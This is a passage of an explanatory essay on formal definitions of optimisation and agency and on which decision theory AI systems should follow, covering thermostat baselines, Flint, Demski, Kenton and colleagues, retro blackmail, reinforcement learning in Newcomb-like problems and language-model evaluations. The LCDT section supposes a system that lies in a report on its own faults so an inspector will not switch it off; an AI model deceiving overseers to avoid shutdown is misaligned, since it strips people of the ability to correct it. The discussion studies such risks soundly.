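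A third reader compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In one, all the bits must be the same. Only two outputs succeed, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the output must be a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Far more outputs succeed, so the score is lower, although the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we immediately think of a short program that solves it. For a solver that could only try outputs at random, the first task would be harder.

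*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) points out that a ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three should count for more if the second outcome is nearly as good as the first. But it is hard to add utilities to the formula, because the score shouldn't change when every utility is doubled or increased by 100. Neither change affects an agent's choices, which depend only on ratios of differences in utility. One proposal measures utilities from the worst outcome, so its scores change if an even worse outcome is added, even one that has no chance of happening. Under another, doubling the utilities doubles the score. The post doesn't find a measure that meets its requirements.

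### What would have happened without the thermostat

The baseline causes more trouble than the ranking. Suppose we divide the range of a thermometer into 1,024 equal bands, and a thermostat keeps a cellar in the one band its owner wants. If the baseline treats every band as equally likely, the thermostat has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. But an unheated cellar is not equally likely to be at every temperature. Suppose it would have been in the right band one time in four without the thermostat. Then the score is only

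$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{4} = 2 \text{ bits}$$

The second figure is more useful because it measures only the difference the thermostat made. It also depends on what would have happened without the thermostat, and a thermostat can be absent in several ways. The other probabilities in this table are invented too.

| What replaces the thermostat | Chance of the right temperature | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
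| A temperature drawn at random from the whole range | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| A switch stuck at "on" | 1 in 64 | 6 bits |
| A switch stuck at "off" | 1 in 4 | 2 bits |
| A backup thermostat that takes over | Almost certain | Almost 0 bits |

In the last row, the original thermostat gets almost no credit, although it did all the temperature regulation. None of this requires a predictor or a copy.

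*Towards Measures of Optimisation* takes the baseline to be what we would expect if we did nothing, or took some default action. One commenter replied that finding the right default is the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in the desert, and the measure can reflect this only if the default distribution already does. Another worried that if the baseline reflects an observer's knowledge, then someone who knew everything would find nothing surprising and so see no optimisation. Someone answered that the observer should ask how surprising the result would be *if* no optimiser were present, which is possible even for someone who knows that there is one. This lets an all-knowing observer detect optimisation, but we still have to decide what to put in the optimiser's place.

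With a real thermostat, we can at least choose a row and run the experiment, for example by unplugging the thermostat on some nights and recording the temperature. This is harder when an agent has copies. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each Emmy gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $4 and the other gets nothing. To measure what one Emmy's deliberation achieved, we might replace it with a fair coin toss. We could do this in her room alone and leave the other Emmy's button as it was, or we could replace the decision function that both of them run, so that a single toss sets both buttons.

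| What happened | Coin replaces one Emmy | Coin replaces the shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, and she got $3 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both defected, and she got $1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the top row, if the other Emmy cooperates anyway, a coin toss would get this Emmy either $3 or $4. She was certain to do at least as well without thinking, so her thinking gets no credit. If the toss sets both buttons, she gets $3 or $1, so her chance of getting at least $3 is one half. In the bottom row, a toss that sets only her button would get her $0 or $1, so her chance of getting at least $1 is one half. If the toss sets both buttons, she is certain to get at least $1.

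The first column varies what CDT varies, and the second varies what FDT varies, so people who disagree about what Emmy should do can also disagree about which pair of Emmys was optimising. More data cannot settle this, because they already agree on every payoff and probability. This supports Bensinger's claim. "Without the agent" can mean without this physical object or without this computation. The difference hardly matters for a single thermostat, but it reverses the result for a program with a copy.

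### Flint's optimising systems

One way to avoid the baseline is to stop singling out an agent. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization* (2020), defines an optimising system as a whole physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and does so even if something disturbs it on the way. If *B* is the basin, *T* is the target set, and φ<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) is the state that the system reaches from *x* after time *t*, then

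$$x \in B \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi_t(x) \in T \ \text{ for all large enough } t, \quad \text{with } T \text{ a small part of } B$$

His first example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps correct it and the answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Another example is a ball in a valley, which rolls back to the bottom after a push. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust in some ways, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but more fragile in others, since changing a single bit of the robot's memory might stop it working.

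A thermostat and the cellar it regulates together qualify as an optimising system if the temperature recovers after someone leaves the door open. A satellite doesn't qualify, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a small region of space, but it doesn't qualify either, because spilled water does not go back into the bottle.

A growing tree is also an optimising system, but no part of the tree does the optimising while another part undergoes it. Flint concludes that we shouldn't always expect an answer to whether something is an optimiser. A person trying to get rich needs a liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is optimising for money makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

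Flint says that Demski and Garrabrant strongly inspired his approach. His definition of optimisation has no input or output channels and no boundary around an agent. It still involves counterfactuals, but these concern where the same physical laws would take the system from a different starting state, and they don't require a program to return an output that its own code rules out.

A reviewer on LessWrong was more critical of Flint's definition. Flint himself says it is close to what mathematicians call an attractor, and the reviewer added that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system pushed to another point in the basin will still reach the target, by the definition of a basin. The reviewer's main complaint was that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a spreading infection or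 a warming climate only moves in one direction. The reviewer thought that nearly all the difficulty of embedded agency lies in defining learning without bringing back the separation between agent and world, and that Flint's definition doesn't help with this.

The five-and-ten problem suggests another limitation of Flint's definition. The proof-searching Emmy takes the $5 whenever she searches for long enough. If she and her environment form an optimising system, its target is the state in which she holds the $5. That correctly describes where the system ends up, but the definition gives no way to say that she wanted the $10 and made a mistake. Flint leaves choice out of the definition, which avoids the problem of evaluating actions that an agent doesn't take.

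### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski argues that people use "optimisation" for two different things, selection and control. A selection process can try any candidate, get feedback on how good it is and try again, so only the final output matters. A program that searches for good settings for a neural network is an example. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path and can't go back and try again, so everything it does along the way counts.

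The difference affects how we measure optimisation. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,024 thermostat designs in a model house and picks the best. Compared with choosing a design at random, that is 10 bits of selection. The baseline is clear because the computer tried every design. The chosen thermostat then controls the temperature of an actual house through a single winter. Its target is small only compared with things that might have happened but didn't, so measuring its optimisation involves "all the technical problems of evaluating counterfactuals", as Demski puts it.

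Powerful controllers often have a selection process inside them. A chess program has to win the game it is playing, which is a control problem, and it chooses its moves by searching through possible ones. Demski judges the search by how well it finds options that are good according to the program's model, and the controller by what actually happens. So if the engineer's model house was inaccurate, excellent selection could still produce poor control.

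Demski was responding to a proposal that counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well. He points out that this excludes plants and perhaps guided missiles, which achieve complicated things without such a search. However, he doesn't divide objects cleanly into selectors and controllers. Selection and control may be two ways of analysing the same object, since decision theory treats a controller as if it were selecting from a list of actions.

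The proof-searching Emmy shows what can go wrong when an embedded agent does this, because she never tests the value she assigned to the bill she doesn't take. An engineer, by contrast, could rerun a simulation that gave a good thermostat an absurd score. Demski ended his post still somewhat confused about how decision theory applies to things in the world.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

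Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of getting it are

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

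$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{left}) = 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.3$$

If an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, the two figures swap. A mouse that has had time to learn this will go left, which shows that it was going right *because* of the cheese.

The formal version adds a second variable for each ordinary one, to represent the rule that governs it. The rule for the mouse's move is a decision rule, and the rule for the cheese's position is a probability distribution. An experimenter can change a rule for many rounds, which gives the mouse time to adapt, or change what happens in a single round, before the mouse can adapt. Under certain assumptions, Kenton and colleagues' algorithms can use a full set of these experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which goals those decisions serve.

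The thermostat's classification is different under this definition. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the cellar, the thermostat would still switch the heater on whenever the cellar got cold, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reward, the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy left after training generally isn't one by itself.

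Kenton and colleagues object that Flint leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent. Their method finds the boundary by experiment, whereas with Cartesian frames, the person who draws the matrix chooses it. The counterfactuals their method needs are also manageable, because an experimenter can carry them out, for example by moving the cheese. But the method assumes that the experimenter stands outside the system, has already chosen the variables and knows how to set each one, and no agent inside the system is in that position with respect to itself.

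Kenton and colleagues say they were motivated by the risk that a wrong causal model leads to mistakes about the safety of a machine learning system. Their idea that agents are moved by reasons comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and their mathematics comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. Their definition doesn't depend on any decision dilemma. If anything, their work influenced the study of decision theories, since *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* applied the same kind of graph to them a year later.

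In a related 2025 result, Jonathan Richens (one of Kenton's co-authors) and colleagues proved that an agent must contain a model of its world if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we could offer the mouse a choice between two goals, slipping at most *k* times in 100 moves or slipping more than *k* times. A capable mouse chooses whichever is more likely, so it will change its choice when *k* is around 25, which reveals that it slips on about a quarter of its moves. The better the agent performs, and the longer the goals it can handle, the more accurate the recovered model has to be. An agent that only pursues immediate goals need not contain such a model.

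This result also doesn't rely on decision dilemmas. Its agent is dualistic and can see the environment's whole state. The theorem doesn't establish whether the model includes the agent, and Emmy would need a model that does.

### Whether normative claims can explain anything

The critic who debated Bensinger in 2019 thought that studying decision theories would help only indirectly with questions about how decision-making works, because normative claims typically have no empirical or mathematical implications. If someone established that we ought to maximise pleasure, computer scientists would learn very little about how minds or machines decide. The critic expected them to learn just as little from a proof that CDT, or one of its rivals, is the correct criterion of rightness.

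The examples support this for verdicts. If a philosopher proved that the Emmys ought to defect, Legg and Hutter's formula and a thermostat's behaviour would stay the same. A researcher could accept the proof and still replace the shared function with a coin toss to measure what the function achieves.

As well as a verdict, studying a dilemma can produce mathematical facts that someone with no opinion about rationality can check. For example, no environment in *E* can represent transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, and the twins' scores change places when the baseline changes. Both facts come from trying to calculate what a definition implies in an awkward case. This fits Bensinger's reply that writing algorithms for decision rules had clarified both the rules and issues such as logical uncertainty. The spurious proof about the $10 supports his claim about the rules, since nobody would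 have found it without writing Emmy as a program. There is little evidence for his claim about logical uncertainty beyond his own account of the history.

Bensinger's claim is less convincing if it means that the dilemmas will supply the definitions. Legg, Hutter and Yudkowsky published their definitions before UDT existed, and Kenton, Richens and their colleagues worked from causal models and learning theory. Flint credits work on embedded agency, and Demski, who helped write that work, recognised that control depends on counterfactuals, but neither offers a way to measure how much an embedded agent has optimised. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research group's wiki, still lists finding a formal definition among the group's core problems.

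A final definition may not be achievable. Rice and Manheim distinguish the case for "deconfusion", research meant to make it possible to think about a subject without contradiction, from the case for a precise theory of agency. Deconfusion can succeed even if no one ever finds a precise theory. Learning that "without the agent" is ambiguous counts as progress in deconfusion, but anyone who needs a figure for a program with copies still has to choose what the coin replaces.

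## Deciding whether to give an AI system a particular decision theory

An engineer who is about to build an AI system can't wait for an agreed definition of optimisation. The system may meet copies of itself, or people who have studied it closely enough to predict it, and it will respond to them somehow, whether or not anyone planned how. There are at least five approaches:

- Build an agent that follows UDT or FDT. This is close to the early view at MIRI that Dai remembers, on which people had to solve decision theory before building AGI.
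- Start with CDT and let the agent rewrite itself. Soares and Fallenstein examined this idea and argued against relying on it.
- Restrict the agent's reasoning to make it safer, even if it then chooses less well. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed a restriction of this kind, called LCDT, in 2021.
- Train the system to behave in chosen ways in particular dilemmas. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* calls for research into how training shapes such behaviour.
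- Leave the theory open, and make sure the system can find and correct its own errors. Dai favours this.

### Why the correct theory may be a bad design

Even CDT recommends that the manufacturer of the two Emmys build cooperators. Similar reasoning applies to a company that is about to build Emmy to face Newcomb's problem and hand over her winnings. If the predictor will study the finished design before deciding whether to fill box B, building an agent that takes one box will cause the predictor to expect that choice and fill the box. CDT therefore recommends that the company build an agent that takes one box rather than one that follows CDT.

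This result depends on the order of events. Suppose the predictor instead studied the company, forecast which design it would choose, and filled the box before the engineers started work. The design can no longer affect what is in the box, so CDT recommends building an agent that takes both boxes, because that design earns $1,000 more whatever the box contains. FDT still recommends building an agent that takes one, because the predictor's forecast came from a model of the company's decision.

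Rival criteria lead to the same design for most dilemmas, but the critic who debated Bensinger in 2019 came to suspect that they might lead to different designs for cooperation between agents with no causal connection.

Which decision theory designers should give an AI system seems to depend partly on the theory they use to make that choice. Suppose two companies, whose engineers had the same training and think alike, are each designing an agent, and the two agents will play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Under causal decision theory, each company should build a defector, because its design has no effect on its rival's. Under evidential or functional decision theory, each should build a cooperator if the engineers are similar enough. The theories can disagree in this way when the designers are already linked to someone else, but they agree when the choice of design matters only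 through the agent that gets built.

### The successor that CDT would choose

An agent that can rewrite its own code can do for itself what the company did. If Emmy follows CDT and expects to meet a predictor next week, she will switch to a rule that takes one box. As Bensinger complained, that rule ignores links that arose before the switch. Someone might conclude that the starting theory hardly matters, since the agent will repair it.

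The retro blackmail problem, which Soares and Fallenstein discuss in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), is a counterexample. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. He can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to the system and as much to himself, unless the system pays him $100 million to stop it. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself after he obtains the copy but before he decides whether to release it.

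Let *r* be the probability that he releases the virus. Under CDT, the system treats *r* as fixed, because rewriting itself now does not change the copy he is studying. In millions of dollars, its expected losses are

$$\text{remain willing to pay: } 100\,r \qquad\qquad \text{become a refuser: } 150\,r$$

Becoming a refuser looks worse for any *r* above zero, so the system stays willing to pay. The researcher can work this out from the copy, so he releases the virus and collects the money. A UDT agent treats *r* as depending on its policy. *r* is close to one if the agent would pay and close to zero if it would refuse, so it refuses, and the researcher leaves it alone.

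Bensinger cites this case as evidence that CDT's successor still performs badly. He asks why not switch to UDT entirely if the agent ends up with something like UDT plus an arbitrary starting date.

In this case, a designer who accepts CDT and finishes the system before anyone copies its code has a causal reason to make it refuse, because the researcher will then see a system that refuses. It would be a mistake to leave this change to the agent, because its successor will ignore the link between its own choices and any copies or forecasts made before the change.

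### Building in UDT or FDT

A designer might want to install UDT or FDT to get an agent that takes one box and refuses blackmail, but neither theory has a full formal definition. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* argues that FDT is right although unfinished. One reader replied that telling Claude, Anthropic's language model, to follow FDT exactly would probably be "dangerously suboptimal". The reader preferred to explain to Claude what a good theory should achieve, including handling cases correctly where one agent's choice depends logically on another's, and why this matters.

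A developer would give a language model a decision theory by writing instructions or choosing training examples, not by programming a formula. The model itself would have to fill the gaps in the theory, and the developer might not know how it had done so.

Even a finished decision theory would not make an AI system kind, as Soares argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). An agent following a theory such as FDT cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants. In the twin dilemma, Emmy cooperates because her copy's choice depends on hers. If the other player would cooperate whatever she did, then under FDT she would defect and take the $4.

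Soares rejects the hope that a powerful AI system would share its gains with the people who built it, as the traveller in the desert pays the driver who rescued him. The driver can tell who will pay, but Soares doubts that people could tell which AI systems would share their gains.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose people help a system if they expect it to repay them, and their forecasts are right with probability *s*. Being helped is worth *V* to the system and repaying costs it *c*. A policy of repaying is worth *s*(*V* − *c*), and a policy of not repaying is worth (1 − *s*)*V*. Repaying is better when

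$$s \;>\; \frac{V}{2V-c}$$

If repayment uses up half of what the system gained, it is worthwhile only if people's forecasts of the system's behaviour are right more than two thirds of the time. If it uses up 1 per cent, just over 50.25 per cent is enough. Soares's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how poorly people can predict what the system will do. If their forecasts are no better than chance, even the smallest repayment isn't worth making. If they are slightly better, FDT might recommend a small one, though the system would be making it in exchange for help, not out of kindness. The exchange also depends on people withholding help from systems they distrust, which a company in a hurry might not do.

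### Restricting what the agent takes into account

An agent that follows LCDT reasons as CDT recommends, except that it treats its action as having no influence on the decision of any other agent, including its own future self. Shimi and Hubinger proposed LCDT as a way to prevent deception, since deceiving people means influencing what they decide, and nobody offers the theory as an account of rational choice.

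Suppose a system whose goal is to stay on writes a report on its own faults, and an inspector reads the report and decides whether to switch the system off. The inspector would switch it off 90 per cent of the time after an honest report and 10 per cent of the time after a false one, so CDT recommends lying. Under LCDT, the system estimates what the inspector will do before it chooses a report. If it assigns equal probability to writing each report, it estimates a 50 per cent chance of being switched off. It holds that estimate fixed while it compares the reports, so lying gives it no advantage.

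A system that cannot expect its reports to change how anyone acts gains nothing from honesty either. If a false report were slightly shorter and the system had any reason to save effort, it would write the false one. This restriction would also hamper a system meant to teach or persuade.

The designer must also specify which parts of the environment count as agents. If the system models the inspector as an ordinary mechanism, the protection disappears. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents might help, but only if someone outside the system can run the experiments it requires.

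LCDT is designed to give a wrong answer about influence. It would be a poor theory of what an embedded agent can bring about, but this doesn't count against it as a safety measure.

### Leaving the theory open

Dai doubts that people will settle decision theory in time, so he would prefer a very capable system to be good enough at philosophy to find the flaws in whatever theory it starts with. It seems bad to him to use a superhuman amount of computation on anything else until that philosophical work supports doing so.

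He has described two ways to build such a system. Its designers could have it consult the minds of human philosophers, even if the designers don't understand what doing philosophy involves. Or they could come to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm.

One commenter asked how anyone could trust a system to remove its own flaws if nobody can verify that it has none. Dai replied that small errors may matter less in a method of doing philosophy than in a decision theory. He guesses that the correct method has a larger basin of attraction, meaning that a system can start further from it and still correct itself. His evidence is that people don't seem to have a decision theory that leads them to the correct one, but may well have a method of doing philosophy that leads them to the correct method.

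Another commenter found the plan circular, because we would need a safe AI system to solve decision theory and a solution to decision theory to make the system safe. Dai sees no feasible way to avoid leaving some of the work to the AI. He would prefer a worldwide agreement not to build AGI until researchers have studied the safety problems exhaustively, but he doesn't think that is realistic.

In retro blackmail, a system that uses CDT to judge proposed repairs will reject the repair that would make it refuse to pay. Dai's approach works only if the system can question the standard it uses to judge repairs, as well as the rule it is repairing.

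### What reinforcement learners learn

Most AI developers do not write a decision theory into their systems. They use training methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned rewards. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyses what some of these methods teach when the environment responds to the learner's policy as well as to its actions.

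Their everyday example is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, without other drivers knowing which. The experiment may show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But once many self-driving cars drive carefully, people learn that these cars always give way, and cut in front of them. Careful driving then takes longer and prevents fewer accidents than the experiment suggested. Random experiments mislead Demski and Garrabrant's security guard in the same way.

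Bell and colleagues study learners that keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy, which is to take one box with probability *p*. Box A holds 5, and box B holds 10 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10p \qquad \text{both boxes: } 10p+5 \qquad \text{the policy as a whole: } 5+5p$$

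The policy earns the most, 10, at *p* = 1. But at every value of *p*, taking both boxes earns the learner 5 more than taking one, so it shifts towards taking both until *p* falls to zero and it earns 5.

The general theorem uses the philosophical notion of ratifiability. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the environment is responding to that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if the learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action it rates highest, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to take both boxes. When an opponent follows the same policy as the learner, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. In the twin dilemma, the learner can therefore settle only on defecting.

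If the learner stops trying other actions too early, it may never discover that taking both boxes pays more. It can then settle on taking one box, and it does better because it never made that discovery.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will wait for him in that city. The traveller's only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes whichever action it currently rates highest can't follow that policy, so it can't settle on any. Other learners choose more randomly at first and gradually become more decisive. In a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that such learners reliably settled on it if they became decisive slowly enough. But in a form of rock-paper-scissors where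 a loss is penalised ten times as much as a win is rewarded, the simulated learners kept switching between actions. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never settle in that game but haven't proved it.

These results do not show that reinforcement learning always produces followers of CDT, because much depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary environment in which taking one box pays more. A standard learner will then take one box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because an AI system can choose randomly while someone who reads its code knows the probabilities.

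The learner's design also affects which decision theory it follows. Bell and colleagues note that systems which assign values to whole policies, instead of single actions, tend to learn the policy that EDT recommends. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds environments that store a copy of the agent and respond to how it would have acted after a different history. For example, the environment can check what the agent would have done if all its past rewards had been zero. In these environments too, taking one box is the optimal strategy for Newcomb's problem, so a learner that takes both boxes fails at its designers' task of collecting as much reward as possible.

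Whoever assigns the rewards can also affect which decision theory a system appears to follow. Oesterheld (2019) studied an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of the agent's choices using a decision theory of their own. If the overseer in Newcomb's problem sees only which boxes the agent takes and scores that choice by EDT, taking one box earns a higher score. Because the choice causes the score, even an agent that follows CDT will take one box. If the overseer instead opens the boxes and rewards the agent for the money inside, the agent's own theory determines its choice. A developer may therefore be teaching a decision theory through the scoring rule without having chosen one.

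Bell and colleagues' model specifies the reward for every action under every policy, including actions that the policy never takes. In the five-and-ten problem, Emmy needs this information about the bill she does not take. In the model, the researchers supply it when they define the environment, so the model does not explain what it means for an agent to have been able to act differently.

### What language models say about decision theory

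A language model can both face Newcomb's problem and discuss it. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) tests how models reason about such problems. Some questions test capability, such as whether a model can work out what CDT or EDT recommends in a given case. Others test attitude by asking what the model would do or which theory it agrees with. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to EDT.

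Anthropic ran the same kind of evaluation on Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 and reported the same trend. Some readers suspected that the models were really moving towards FDT, which the dataset doesn't score separately. Yudkowsky suggested looking for FDT's pattern of answers across the classic dilemmas, since FDT recommends smoking in the smoking lesion, as CDT does, and taking one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does.

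Emery Cooper, who helped create the dataset, looked at the questions where Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Setting aside 16 that also tested other attitudes left 17. Cooper judged that EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of these, so the model was departing from both theories. Ordinary EDT differs from both FDT and updateless EDT on only two. On one of the 13, a disguised smoking lesion problem, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although Cooper thinks FDT and a careful version of EDT both recommend the opposite. The trend is therefore about as compatible with EDT as with FDT. The dataset's creators tentatively plan to add questions that measure updatelessness separately.

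No major developer appears to have said publicly which decision theory it wants its models to follow. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) list no section on decision theory.

### Training a model in the twin dilemma

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment on whether training in dilemmas can change these attitudes. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, faced another instance of itself in each training problem, often in a realistic setting such as two market stalls setting prices. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the other player lost 1.

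The model answered each problem 16 times. The training program scored each answer by how it would do, on average, against the others in the group, and reinforced answers that beat the group's average. If a share *c* of a large group cooperates, the scores are

$$\text{cooperate: } 2c-1 \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } 2c \qquad\qquad \text{group average: } c$$

Cooperating therefore scores below average, and defecting above it, whenever the group contains both. Training pushes *c* towards zero, which lowers the group's average score. Bell and colleagues' learner likewise moves towards taking both boxes, because both methods compare actions while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Their theorem doesn't cover the method used on Kimi, which adjusts the policy directly without estimating the value of each action.

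After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions from Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset, 24 answers moved from favouring only EDT to favouring only CDT and two moved the other way, a net change of about 32 per cent of the answers that had favoured only EDT. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating in the twin dilemma was irrational. Afterwards, it said so in 18 of 20 trials. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it still answered no all 20 times.

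Training a model on a narrow set of choices can change what it says about philosophy, but the change can disappear when someone words the question differently. Training on one dilemma at a time may therefore not produce good behaviour reliably. A developer who trains systems against each other for unrelated reasons might also push them towards causal decision theory by accident.

The size of that effect in practice is unknown. The researchers chose an artificial setup that would produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that a commercial developer would train a model on problems that copy the twin dilemma so closely. The pressure towards CDT may be weaker and less consistent in ordinary training with many agents, and a developer might easily reverse it with further training. One reader who prefers FDT also thought that defecting was probably the right choice under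 FDT in this particular setup. If so, the training rewarded a choice that is right under both theories.

For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT in all 100 trials when asked which theory they preferred. This is striking, given how few academic philosophers accept FDT, but it shows only how the models answer when asked directly.

### How models treat players similar to themselves

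In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models behaved in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and collected ten decisions from each model at each level.

| Model | What it did as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0 per cent; always cooperated from somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent |
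| GPT-5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, in 70 per cent of trials; above that, fell back to never cooperating |
| GPT-4o | Chose fairly randomly at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. According to a separate model that read it, the players' written reasoning referred to their own payoff throughout and seldom to the welfare of both, so the cooperation did not seem to come from concern for the other player. As the stated similarity rose, the reasoning more often included the argument that players who think alike will choose alike.

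A designer who wants models to cooperate with their copies might welcome this, but the behaviour is easy to disturb. Some models cooperated less when the instructions called the same scale a measure of difference. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. An opponent could exploit such a model by claiming to resemble it.

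The models also differed in their written reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, as CDT treats the twin, even at 100 per cent similarity. Other models took the similarity score as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same choice. They then had to assume what it would do otherwise. Most assumed it would defect, and a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did.

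That supposition can determine whether a model cooperates. Take the payoffs from the two Emmys' game. If a model assumes that the other player defects whenever similarity doesn't make their choices match, cooperating is worth 3*b* and defecting is worth 1, so the model cooperates if *b* is above one third. A model that assumes the other player makes the opposite choice in those cases cooperates only if *b* is above two thirds. At 50 per cent similarity, the first model would cooperate and the second would defect, although both have the same payoffs, similarity score and aim of earning as much as possible.

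Kundu and colleagues build their own theory on a third supposition. Both players start with the same strategy, and if one considers switching, the other makes the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise does not change. In the Emmys' game, mutual cooperation is then stable when *b* is at least one third. When *b* is zero, the theory reduces to Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is one, it selects the strategy that is best if everyone adopts it. They offer the theory mainly as a description of how language models reason. It fits several of the models well, but this does not establish what a model ought to suppose about its twin.

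## Judging whether the research has been worth doing

Kundu and colleagues could check their theory against what language models did. Most work on decision dilemmas has no such test, so anyone judging whether it was worth doing has to decide what it was meant to achieve. Rice and Manheim found that people arguing about agent foundations were often unclear about this, and distinguished four arguments for the research.

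### Four cases and what each must deliver

| Case | What the research must deliver | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some results that help with AI safety | No such results, or results that mainly speed up the building of more capable AI |
| Deconfusion | Clearer thinking about agency that helps people make AI systems safe, with or without an exact theory | Clearer thinking that is too vague to use, or another field that gets there sooner |
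| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced system from the ground up | Good reasoning turns out to be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory is too costly or too late |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to foresee roughly how any advanced system will act | An advanced system that the theory can't handle |

Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend, because it doesn't compare agent foundations with any other research. The other three cases come with the much bolder claim that nobody can make advanced AI safe without this work. Someone can believe the research clears up real confusions and still reject that claim.

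Rice and Manheim explain the difference between specification and prediction with two symbols from logic. Let *P*(*x*) mean "we can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system *x* will act". The two cases then need a theory that makes these statements true:

$$\text{specification: } \exists x\, P(x) \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \forall x\, P(x)$$

The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all". A single system that the theory can't explain would refute the statement about prediction, but even a thousand would not refute the statement about specification. So if UDT doesn't help us understand a program that plays Go, that weakens only the case for prediction. The case for specification is weaker if the one system that theorists understand is slow and expensive, because companies may build something else, and *P*(*x*) will be true of a machine that nobody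 runs. Developers need a theory that covers the systems people will build, which is a stronger requirement than "there exists" and a weaker one than "for all".

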